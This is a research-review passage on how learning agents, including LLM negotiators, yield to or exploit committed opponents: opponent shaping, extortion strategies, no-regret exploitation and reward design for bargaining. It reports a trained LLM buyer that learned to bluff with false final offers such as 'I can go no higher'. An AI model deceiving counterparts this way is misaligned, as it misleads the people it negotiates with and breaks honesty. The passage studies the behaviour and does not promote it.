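| 1 and 3 | 9.8 | 33.0 |
| 3 and 3 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 3 and 10 | 39.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 10 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 and 30 | 9.8 | 29.4 |

A look-ahead setting of 3 did best overall, beating opponents with both lower and higher settings. An agent with a setting of 10 yielded completely to one with a setting of 1, so anticipating more of the opponent's learning can make an agent easier to exploit.

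In one pairing that used a related method, the winning agent stopped using its predictions and went straight, leaving the other agent to swerve or crash. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The rules gave the agent no way to bind itself, but it had learned a policy that no longer depended on the other driver. Such a policy has much the same effect as a commitment on an opponent that keeps learning.

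When both agents try it, they can end up crashing repeatedly. With a simplified version of either method and a large look-ahead, both agents learned to go straight. Agents that keep crashing would normally learn to swerve, but each of these expected the other to swerve next, so both kept going straight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same methods usually led to mutual cooperation.

Hutter's small ultimatum game shows how an agent might learn to refuse instead. A proposer with $10 can split it evenly or keep $8, and the responder can accept or reject the uneven split. An ordinary learning responder always moves toward accepting, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder with enough look-ahead sometimes moves toward refusing, because it takes into account that the proposer earns more by splitting evenly if fewer than five eighths of its uneven offers are accepted (8 × 5/8 = 5). Like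 Advantage Alignment, this reasoning works only against an opponent that can still change its behavior.

Language models can also learn to yield. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of Google's small Gemma 2 models on repeated Chicken. If both players swerved, each scored 2. If only one swerved, it scored 1 and the other scored 3. If neither swerved, they crashed and each lost 5. When both models learned in the ordinary way, every run ended with one going straight and the other swerving.

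The researchers then replaced one model with a "shaper". The two played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updated after each game, but the shaper updated only after all five, using its total reward, so its training took into account how its play affected what the other model learned. The shaper soon swerved much less, and ended up earning 2.98 per round to the learner's 1.01. Even learners that initially went straight about three quarters of the time gave way, earning 1.05.

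The shaper also had a fuller record of past play, but this does not seem to explain its success. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a fuller record of the current game. It won most runs with one set of move labels but lost every run when they changed its opponent's labels. The experiments used a single 2-billion-parameter model that could choose only between two moves and could not talk, so they don't show how a larger model would do in a negotiation.

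### Outlasting a stubborn opponent

In these experiments, the learner that yielded was usually right to do so, given how its opponent had come to play. But some stubborn opponents eventually give in, and an agent that yields too soon never learns that they would have. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005; a different Hutter) compared two general-purpose learners that handled such an opponent differently.

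In their version of Chicken, a player gets 4 points for going straight while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. The stubborn opponent swerves only after the learner has gone straight three times in a row. Over those three rounds the learner earns 3 points less than it would by swerving, and it makes up the difference in the first round in which the opponent swerves.

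One of the learners, AIξ, estimates how the opponent will respond to each move and plans up to eight moves ahead. It gave in to the stubborn opponent, though it beat a milder one that swerved after two rounds. Its estimates help explain why. When both players have gone straight and the opponent goes straight again, AIξ estimates a 1/3 chance that the opponent will swerve after the next round in which both go straight. After another failure, the estimate falls to 1/4. Holding out therefore looks less promising after each failure, even though the opponent is getting closer to giving way.

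The other learner, FoE (Follow or Explore), chooses among 16 fixed rules of play, such as always going straight. It tries each rule for a block of rounds, with blocks that lengthen over time, and keeps experimenting with rules that have done badly. It therefore held out long enough to see the stubborn opponent swerve, and learned to dominate it.

FoE was not the stronger learner in general. It learned much more slowly, over 20,000 rounds where AIξ often needed fewer than 100, and played almost at random at first. Against each other, AIξ usually settled on going straight before FoE had learned anything, and FoE then learned to swerve. In a minority of runs, FoE went straight often enough at the start that AIξ swerved instead. An agent that learns fast is more likely to get its way with a slower learner, but it is still vulnerable to an opponent that is only pretending to be immovable unless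 it also explores thoroughly.

Faced with the demand for 80 units, FoE refuses long enough to learn whether the lock-in is real. This works only when it meets the same opponent many times. Against a driver who never swerves, FoE should eventually learn to yield too, because in theory it is guaranteed to do about as well in the long run as the best of its rules.

### Why good learners give way

A mathematical result shows how general the problem is. Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round, if its opponent's behavior had stayed the same. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

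If the opponent demands 80 in every round, accepting always earns 20, so each refusal adds 20 to the agent's regret. An agent can meet the standard if it refuses 10 times in the first 100 rounds and 100 times in the first 10,000, because its refusal rate falls from 10% to 1%, but not if it keeps refusing 10% of the demands.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves a general version of this. Under mild assumptions, a player who repeatedly meets a no-regret learner can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy when the other player makes a best response to it. In Hutter's version of Chicken, the Stackelberg value is 40, and the learner gets 0. In the division game, an opponent could commit to demanding 99.

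The opponent can commit just by repeating its choice. The agent learns of the commitment from its own results, so the opponent doesn't have to announce it, whereas Schelling's buyer had to make sure that the seller knew about the bet. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) explains that the opponent can work out what to repeat if it knows the agent's payoffs, and otherwise must first learn from how the agent responds.

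Agents that mostly choose whatever has earned the most so far, as many common algorithms do, are even easier to exploit. Deng and colleagues showed that in some games with three or more choices, an opponent can get more than the Stackelberg value from them by changing its behavior over time. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites the case of a seller who takes almost all the gains from trade from a buyer that learns this way. Under a stricter standard, no-swap-regret, the agent must have little to gain in hindsight from replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. Algorithms that meet this standard limit the opponent to the Stackelberg value, which is still as much as it could have gained by committing first.

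Regret compares the agent's choices while holding the opponent's behavior fixed. It therefore leaves out the main argument for refusing, which is that an agent known to refuse might receive fairer offers. Poland and Hutter recognized a related problem, which is why FoE tries its rules for several rounds at a time.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually gains immediately by resisting an exploiter, but a well-designed opponent can remove this advantage. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does.

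For an extorter, the relation is

s(extorter) − P = χ × (s(opponent) − P)

where s is a player's long-run average score, P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, P is 1. If χ is 3, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is always three times the opponent's.

To enforce this, the extorter needs to remember only the previous round. One strategy with a factor of 3 is as follows.

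| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the opponent always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which the extorter does too. In the long run, c must satisfy

c = (11/13) × c + (7/26) × (1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. The opponent earns 3 when the extorter cooperates and nothing otherwise, an average of 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. The extorter averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73, in the ratio of one to three.

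Other opponents do no better against the same extorter.

| Opponent's policy | Opponent's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Always cooperating is the best response to an extorter, even though it also gives the extorter its highest score. The opponent can hold the extorter's score down to 1, but only by accepting 1 itself. Tit-for-tat leads to this result because the two players eventually both defect, and neither cooperates again. Over a long game, the opponent's choice is therefore much like deciding whether to accept an ultimatum.

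Press and Dyson proved that the opponent can't escape the relation by remembering more of the game or by changing its behavior quickly. They also simulated opponents that improved their own scores in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run, the extorter ended up with its maximum score of 3.94, and the opponent earned 1.59. A larger factor gives the opponent less reason to cooperate, and its best score falls toward 1 as the factor grows without limit.

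Refusing makes sense only if the extorter might change its strategy. An opponent that understands this can hold out for a lower extortion factor, as the responder in an ultimatum game might. But Press and Dyson write that if the extorter has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", the opponent's "resistance is futile". Such an extorter is effectively a committed counterpart, though its demand takes many rounds to become visible.

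Adaptive agents can do worse than concede on the best available terms. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated enough early on to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly withdrew its own cooperation. The shaper averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4, and the learner averaged 0.10. The learner could have had 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by always defecting, so the result reflects poor learning as well as exploitation.

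### People who met an extorter

People do not simply maximize their earnings against an extorter. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, without telling them that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Two programs were extorters, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two, called generous, used similar strategies but let the student come out ahead unless both players cooperated fully. Against any of the four, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

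| | Against extorters | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation rate, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Students' cooperation rate, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who cooperated fully in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |
| Students who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 in 30 |

The extorters earned more than the students they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorters. Against the stronger extorter, a student who cooperated 10% less reduced the extorter's earnings by about 2.9 cents a round and their own by 1.1 cents. The extorter's loss was 2.6 times the student's, close to the ratio of 3 that the extortion factor implies.

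Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment, since many students said they cared about equal outcomes. They considered whether the students had too little time to learn that cooperation paid, but noted that the generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar incentives. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the extorters opened by defecting and never cooperated after a round in which both had defected, so a student had to cooperate first and risk getting nothing for it, whereas the generous programs opened by cooperating and sometimes resumed cooperation on their own. Some of the apparent refusals may therefore have come from students who never discovered what cooperating would earn.

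A later experiment with longer games had a similar result. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew they were playing against a computer, and once they had learned the game they cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous programs. More than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. The players had more time and also knew they faced a computer, so it is unclear which mattered more, though it makes sense to stop punishing a program that can't feel shame or change its strategy.

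Whether people succeed at extortion depends on the incentives on both sides. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. Having the power to replace a partner also helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players with this power became extorters. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not extort, while the extorters' partners averaged 16.1.

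An agent trained only to raise its own score has no such concern for fairness, so it should behave like Press and Dyson's simulated opponents rather than Hilbe and colleagues' students. The programs the students played against could not respond to their refusal to be extorted. But because of that refusal, anyone choosing between an extortionate program and a generous one to play these students would have earned more with the generous one.

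### From varied partners to extortion

Weis and colleagues found that variety among training partners can itself create an agent that others can extort. They ran the process one stage at a time to find out why playing against random strategies had led their sequence models to cooperate. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1.

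They first trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to work out which one it was facing and move toward the best response within the same 100-round game. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change while it played, so it adapted entirely by using the record of the game so far.

Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one to play against it. The new agent learned extortion, defecting often but rewarding the frozen agent just enough to keep it cooperating. They ran the experiment with two learning methods. In one, the agent predicts how the game will continue and simulates the next 15 rounds before each move, and the extorter earned about 0.9 per round. In the other, a standard method that learns directly from reward, it earned about 1.25. The first extorter earned more than its opponent, but less than the 1 per round it would have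 earned if both had cooperated.

The frozen agent gave in to extorters because it had learned to find the best response to its opponent, and the best response to an extorter is to cooperate. Lack of experience is a poor explanation, since the agent had trained on strategies drawn from the whole range of possible responses to the previous round, and some of these must have come close to Press and Dyson's extorters.

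In the last stage, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative. Each was still adapting during the game, so each could influence the other by rewarding its cooperation, and training reinforced the change over many games. The simulating agents became more cooperative reliably across ten runs. The agents that learned directly from reward also became more cooperative at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

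Two extorters that cannot adapt would do much worse. Press and Dyson's extorter never cooperates after mutual defection, so a pair of them eventually stop cooperating and earn 1 each. Weis and colleagues' extorters avoided this because neither had locked in its strategy. The game probably helped too, since both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and have an obvious equal outcome to move toward. In Hutter's Chicken, agents that tried to steer each other sometimes ended up crashing in every round.

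These stages help to explain why the two changes to the training had led to mutual defection. Without the random strategies, the agents had little need to identify opponents, so they never became adaptive enough to be extorted. For the simulating agents, dropping these strategies also changed their initial training, which had used 200,000 games between random strategies, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of later partners. In the other change, the agents knew from the start who they were facing. They received a fixed opponent's exact probabilities, or a blank entry if the opponent was another learner. An agent with this information can treat other learners separately and always defect against them, without having to find out how they respond.

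### Recognizing an opponent without resisting it

Most remedies for partner overfitting try to produce agents that, like Weis and colleagues' first agent, quickly identify an unfamiliar partner and respond well. An opponent can use this same ability to steer the agent. As with a single ultimatum, whether being steerable is a fault depends on whether the opponent tailored its behavior to the agent. The table compares two policies in a long Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, assuming that any extorter uses an extortion factor of 3.

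| Agent's policy | Average against an extorter that never changes | Average against a counterpart that chooses its strategy to suit the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best response | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 |

A counterpart that can choose its strategy will extort the agent that finds the best response, because extortion earns it 3.73 instead of 3. It will cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent, because extortion would earn it only 1. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average if more than about 45% of would-be extorters choose their strategy to suit the agent. Similarly, when Piche and colleagues trained a model to exploit a reciprocal one, it learned to share.

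Training restraint about commitments could make the problem worse. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the agents came to cooperate because each could extort the other. An extortionate policy is close to a binding demand, so a developer who trains an agent not to make such demands might also remove the pressure that led both sides to cooperate. The agent could then remain like the frozen agent, quick to recognize an extorter and willing to give in. To avoid this, it needs a reason to refuse that still holds when it knows that refusing will leave it worse off than accepting. Several proposed refusal rules are meant to provide such a reason without having the agent commit first.

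## Language-model negotiators trained against a single counterpart

An agent learns the best response only to the opponents it meets, and many developers train a negotiating language model against just one. They freeze another model, have it play the seller or the customer in every practice negotiation, and reward the trainee for the deals it gets. In three studies from 2026 that trained negotiators this way, one agent came to bargain much harder and to present bluffs as final offers, while others became readier to accept poor terms. These results help explain when training with a single partner leads an agent to capitulate and when it leads to ultimatums, although none of the agents had learned restraint about commitments or faced an opponent that could not back down.

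### The cost of one fixed counterpart

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, call the problem the static-counterpart mismatch. An agent learns the habits of its training counterpart and then does worse with others. They measure it as

mismatch = J(training) − J(deployment)

where J is the agent's average reward, first with the counterpart it trained against and then with the counterparts it meets later. Joint-policy correlation, the measure used for laser tag, compares partners from separate runs of the same training, whereas the later counterparts here can be of any kind.

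Wang and colleagues also derive a second expression for the same quantity:

mismatch = Cov(R, 1 − w)

R is the reward from a conversation with the training counterpart, and w is how many times as likely that conversation is with the later counterparts. If the training counterpart gives way to a firm demand half the time, leaving the agent 80 of 100 units, and otherwise insists on an even split, the agent averages 65 units. If later counterparts give way only a tenth of the time, w is 0.2 for conversations that end in 80 and 1.8 for those that end in 50, and the agent averages 53. Both expressions give a mismatch of 12.

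The second expression holds only if the training counterpart sometimes takes every action that later counterparts take. Lock-ins never occur in practice conversations with an accommodating counterpart, so the agent's training record is no basis for predicting its result when one does occur.

### Strangers and copies

In Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls, as in Split No-Comm. But each player's values are private, the players can talk, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Refusing an offer therefore risks a loss, as refusing an ultimatum does.

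Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, with a frozen Qwen-3.5-9B and another with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model. They also trained a pair together, each agent learning from its own reward as the other changed. The table shows how often each agent reached agreement in 1,000 test scenarios. The number in brackets is its average result, calculated from the published averages, on a scale from 0 (no deal) to 1 (every item).

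| Training partner | With that partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen | 89.7% (0.68) | 79.4% (0.29) | 59.6% (0.19) | 56.3% (0.34) |
| Frozen DeepSeek | 86.4% (0.53) | 88.4% (0.52) | 86.4% (0.53) | 46.2% (0.30) |
| Joint training, first agent | 97.4% (0.55) | 94.8% (0.56) | 98.4% (0.57) | 71.9% (0.50) |
| Joint training, second agent | 97.4% (0.79) | 92.9% (0.63) | 92.7% (0.57) | 70.6% (0.49) |

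The agent that trained with Qwen had the largest mismatch, at 0.68 − 0.24 = 0.44, averaging its results with the two larger models. It reached fewer agreements with those models, but that explains only part of the mismatch. In the deals it did reach, it got 76% of the maximum possible with Qwen, a weak partner, but only 36% with GLM-5.2 and 32% with DeepSeek, which were stronger.

The agent trained with DeepSeek did just as well with GLM-5.2, which it had not trained with. But its agreement rate fell from 86.4% to 46.2% when it negotiated with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues treat this fall as evidence of overfitting, but GLM-5.2 was also new to the agent, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain it. Perhaps training with a partner that usually gave in had taught both copies to hold out for a good deal. When the copies did agree, each got about 66% of the most it could have gotten, so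 almost all of the loss came from failed negotiations. If both copies were holding out, this would be the same mutual loss as in the division game, but without either side having committed to anything. However, Wang and colleagues do not report why these negotiations failed, and they counted repeated formatting errors as failures to agree.

Joint training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The two agents reached agreement 97.4% of the time with each other but only about 71% of the time with their own copies. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to conventions that each agent had learned from its partner. The second agent averaged 0.79 with its partner and about 0.60 with the larger models. It had gained an advantage over its training partner, as one of Hutter's learners did in Chicken, but could not fully repeat this with others.

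The larger models were also an easy test of firmness, because they received ordinary game instructions and were not told to bargain hard or stick to a demand. The 98.4% agreement rate with them shows that an agent can reach deals with an unfamiliar counterpart, but not how it would respond to one that demanded nearly everything and stopped talking.

### Three counterparts worse than one

The obvious remedy is to practice with more counterparts. Wang and colleagues tried this in their other task, in which an agent phones people who have shown interest in a car and asks to add them as contacts on the messaging app WeChat. All the agents first learned from about 50,000 transcripts of real calls. In the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played 500 customers with different profiles, and each agent called every customer three times.

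| Training after the transcripts | At least one success in three calls | Success in all three calls | Average success per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 4.8% | 29.9% |
| One frozen customer (Qwen) | 78.8% | 10.4% | 42.9% |
| One frozen customer (DeepSeek) | 84.6% | 19.6% | 52.9% |
| Three frozen customers | 64.2% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| A customer that trained alongside the agent | 89.6% | 23.8% | 58.9% |

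The agent barely improved when it practiced with a customer played by DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 or a large Qwen model, chosen at random. Wang and colleagues suspect that what it learned from the other two models interfered with what it learned from DeepSeek, with which it earned the most reward. They conclude that varying the counterpart does not replace having one that changes gradually as the agent improves.

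That conclusion seems to conflict with the kitchen experiments, where practicing with many frozen partners worked very well. But Strouse and colleagues used up to 128 partners and needed partners at every level of skill, while the three frozen customers here were all highly capable models. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that a developer who adds two or three committed counterparts to an agent's training shouldn't assume the agent will learn the right response to each. They tried only one group of customers on one task, though, so the result doesn't show that varied training fails in general.

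Wang and colleagues' results also depended on how they rewarded the practice customer. In the successful version, the customer earned reward for behaving realistically and the agent for getting the contact. When both earned the same reward, they developed habits that raised their joint score without making real success more likely, and the agent succeeded at least once in three calls with only 38.0% of the test customers. The practice customer had in effect become accommodating, and the agent had learned to rely on its help.

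To keep joint training stable, Wang and colleagues updated the customer half as often as the salesperson and sometimes paired an agent with an older version of its counterpart. Without these measures, the salesperson fell into repetitive scripts after about 25 training steps and never recovered.

### A buyer that learned to hold out

A fixed counterpart can also teach an agent to be demanding. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a frozen copy of the same model. The seller knew its cost, the buyer knew its budget, and each kept its number private. They had six rounds to agree on a price. The buyer's reward for a deal was

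R = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

with a minimum of −1. Ending without a deal earned 0, and offering more than the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

In one test case, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, met resistance, and raised its offer to $56, earning nothing. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and closed at $30, which earned it $26 of the $32.76 between its budget and the seller's cost, or 0.79.

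Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned that lower opening offers led to lower prices, and it cut them sharply. Between steps 12 and 20, its opening offers became so low that the seller kept walking away. Deals were rarer than at any other point in training, negotiations took longer, and the average reward stopped rising because many failures offset a few excellent deals. Between steps 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and deals became more frequent again. After step 30, it lowered its offers again but used more persuasion over more rounds, and it still closed about 90% of the deals.

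The seller was frozen, so only the buyer could adapt, and the deadlock ended when the buyer conceded enough for the seller to deal again. If the seller had been committed to a price just below the buyer's budget, the same training would have led the buyer to accept that price. Instead, the seller usually conceded when pressed, and the buyer learned how to press it.

One of the trained buyer's methods was the false ultimatum, as when it offered $30 for the cologne and told the seller "I can go no higher", although its budget allowed another $26. This was a bluff rather than a binding commitment, and the buyer had never learned to avoid such tactics. Still, the example suggests that rewarding an agent for getting as much as possible from a pliable counterpart could weaken restraint that the agent did have.

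The buyer's skill partly carried over to unfamiliar sellers. Its average reward was 0.77 with the familiar seller and 0.41 with a seller played by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a mismatch of 0.36. Overfitting is probably not the main reason, since GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller. As a buyer, GPT-5.4 earned 0.40 from the Qwen seller but only 0.18 from a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues' measure can't separate a harder opponent from an unfamiliar one unless, as here, another agent faces the same change.

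### The seller that would not budge

Liu and colleagues then instructed the seller to play three hostile characters. The begging seller pleaded for more money, the insulting seller used threats and abuse, and the unyielding seller was told to "Refuse almost every offer the other player makes". The published figures for these sellers seem to count failed negotiations as a zero share of the surplus (the gap between budget and cost), so the table shows them divided by the deal rate.

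| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deals | Its share of the surplus per deal | Untrained buyer's reward | Untrained buyer over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 92.0% | 84% | 0.01 | 10.4% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 76.6% | 91% | −0.02 | 7.8% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73.2% | 68% | −0.16 | 19.0% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40.0% | 33% | −0.37 | 36.7% |

The trained buyer kept slightly more of the surplus per deal when the seller begged than it did with an ordinary seller. Insults and threats cut the buyer's share per deal from 84% to 68%. Stubbornness had the largest effect, reducing the number of deals by more than half and the buyer's share per deal to about 33%.

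The unyielding seller is the closest thing in these studies to a committed counterpart, but it was only instructed to be stubborn and could change its price at any time. If it had held to the cologne's list price of $70, a buyer with $56 could not have bought the bottle, so the seller probably gave way in many of the completed deals. The 40% deal rate would then measure how often the buyer could talk a stubborn seller down, a skill that doesn't help against a seller that cannot lower its price.

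For the same reason, the failed negotiations are not good evidence that the buyer held firm. Holding firm means turning down an unfair price that would still leave the buyer better off, whereas refusing a price above its budget only avoids a loss. Liu and colleagues describe other models' low deal rates with this seller as a critical failure, but walking away was the right choice if the seller's price was above their budget. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high closed only 6.6% of deals and earned close to nothing, but it never went over budget.

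In more than a third of its negotiations with the unyielding seller, the untrained buyer offered more than its budget, and it almost never got a deal. This is worse than capitulating, which still earns an agent a small gain, because a deal above budget would have left the buyer worse off. Training cut the rate of these offers to 1.2%, which shows that a clear penalty can teach a model to stay within its limit under pressure.

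A closer test would fix the seller's price just under the budget, say at $50 for the cologne. Accepting would earn the buyer 6 / 32.76, or 0.18, and refusing would earn 0. Because the training scored each negotiation separately, a buyer that knew the price was final should accept. Liu and colleagues' results do not show whether it would accept or keep offering $30 until time ran out.

### When refusing and giving in earn the same

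Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) used a reward with no such penalty in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They trained two Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to act as both buyer and seller. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then trained by reinforcement learning against a single fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. The tests also included o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

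Imitation made the models more selective, and reinforcement learning undid most of this.

| | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: deals reached when one was possible | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B buyer: share of the surplus per deal | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
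| 8B seller: sales at a loss when no price suited both sides | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Bergemann and colleagues trace the change to the reward, which was

R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of the surplus

Consistency meant that the model did not accept or propose a deal worse than one it had already rejected. The last term was 0 if the model walked away or accepted a deal beyond its own limit. So a seller with a cost of $100 would score the same for refusing $90 as for accepting it, provided its earlier offers had been consistent.

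The training algorithm strengthened the incentive to accept. It played each scenario eight times and credited each attempt with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant. If the opponent makes a final offer, the model accepts it in four of the eight attempts, and the other parts of the reward are equal, each acceptance gets a credit of about 1 and each refusal about −1, even when their rewards differ only slightly.

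| Final offer | Reward for accepting | Reward for refusing | Credit for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model 20% of the surplus | 0.20 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Leaves the model 1% of the surplus | 0.01 | 0 | +0.98 |
| Leaves the model with a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny gain count almost as much as a larger one. In the division game, this training would push the model to accept a locked-in demand for 99 units about as strongly as it would for a demand for 80. The credit is zero when an offer would leave the model with a loss, so nothing stops a habit of accepting from spreading to those offers, and practice with accommodating partners doesn't prevent this either.

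As a seller, the larger model learned to give way to GPT-4.1 because holding out had lost it too many deals. After imitation training, it closed 49.3% of deals and kept at most about 68% of the surplus in each, for an average share of no more than 0.34 across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99.0% and kept 40.2%, which raised the average to 0.40.

The smaller model as a buyer doesn't fit this explanation. After imitation, it averaged about 0.28 against GPT-4.1, from a deal rate of 69.8% and a 40.8% share of the surplus. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 20.4% of the surplus in each deal, so it could not have averaged more than 0.20 even if it had closed every one. Training had made it worse at what the last term of the reward measured. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from format and consistency, which may have outweighed the rest. A negotiation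 that outgrew the model's context window also received a total reward of zero, which gave attempts that ended quickly a relative advantage.

Liu and colleagues' buyer is another reason to doubt that the reward was the only cause. It too earned nothing for walking away and a share of the surplus for a deal, yet it captured 84% of the surplus. The studies differ in many ways, including model size and the penalty for breaking a budget, but one likely cause of the different results is how the practice opponents responded to refusal. The Qwen seller usually lowered its price, so holding out earned the buyer more, while half of the larger model's negotiations with GPT-4.1 had been ending without a deal. An agent rewarded for each deal separately learns to be as firm as its practice partner allows.

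Bergemann and colleagues propose a penalty for deals beyond the model's limit, more varied opponents, and training that teaches the model to respect its limit before rewarding surplus. The penalty would correct the last row of the table above, but not the first two. An agent could avoid the penalty and still accept any demand that left it with one unit. To teach refusal, training would still have to score several meetings together, with counterparts that make fairer offers once refused.

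### A reward that discounts bad deals

A reward can also make poor deals less tempting without punishing them. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of negotiation. In three of them, including Deal-or-No-Deal, they passed the agent's result z through an S-shaped curve centered on a fair reference result m:

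r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If we apply this curve to the division game, with an even split as the reference, 50 units earn a reward of 0.50 but 20 units earn only 0.13. With the curve, refusing a demand for 80 pays if the probability that the lock-in is real is below about 0.75, up from 0.6 when rewards are proportional to units. If the lock-in is certain, though, 0.13 is still better than nothing, so the agent should still give in.

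Hua and colleagues' trained models conceded more selectively. In a game about dividing camping supplies, the untrained model once asked for all three packages of food and dropped to one after a single rejection, while the trained model insisted on at least two and gave up supplies it valued less. The untrained model conceded too much in 17.3% of games, compared with 13.6% for the trained model and 29.4% for a version that had only imitated other negotiators. Imitation therefore made this model more yielding, whereas it had made Bergemann and colleagues' models more selective.

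Training also made the models reject offers more often, with explicit rejections rising from at most 3% of moves to about 14% in Deal-or-No-Deal and 20% in negotiations over a job. In some games they also gave more ultimatums. Phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" rose from 1% to 11% of messages in the camping game and from 2% to 43% in the job negotiations. But in Deal-or-No-Deal these phrases stayed at 2% while rejections increased, and only 0.5% of games ended without a deal. A model can thus learn to turn down poor offers without declaring its own demands final, at least when the other side is still willing to talk.

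What the model learned in one kind of negotiation did not always carry over to another. Training on Craigslist prices raised its score in a different price negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on that second task raised its Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. But training on the second task also lowered its score in job negotiations from 0.48 to 0.37, and training on scheduling meetings lowered its Craigslist score to 0.17. A developer who teaches an agent restraint in one setting would need to check that the restraint holds in others, even before introducing a counterpart that commits first.

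### When the other side can go elsewhere

All the negotiations so far had two parties, so a counterpart that refused the agent also lost the deal. In a market, the counterpart may have a better offer from someone else. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which nine carriers, each using a different program, negotiated with nine shippers. Every carrier bargained with every shipper at the same time, and a matching procedure then decided which agreements went ahead. Shippers preferred the cheapest carrier, and carriers preferred the shipper that paid the most.

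One of the carriers was a small neural network, not a language model. It trained in isolated negotiations with one opponent at a time, drawn from five types, and earned more reward for agreeing better prices. The table compares it with a similar network that trained against rival carriers and earned its full reward only if it won the match.

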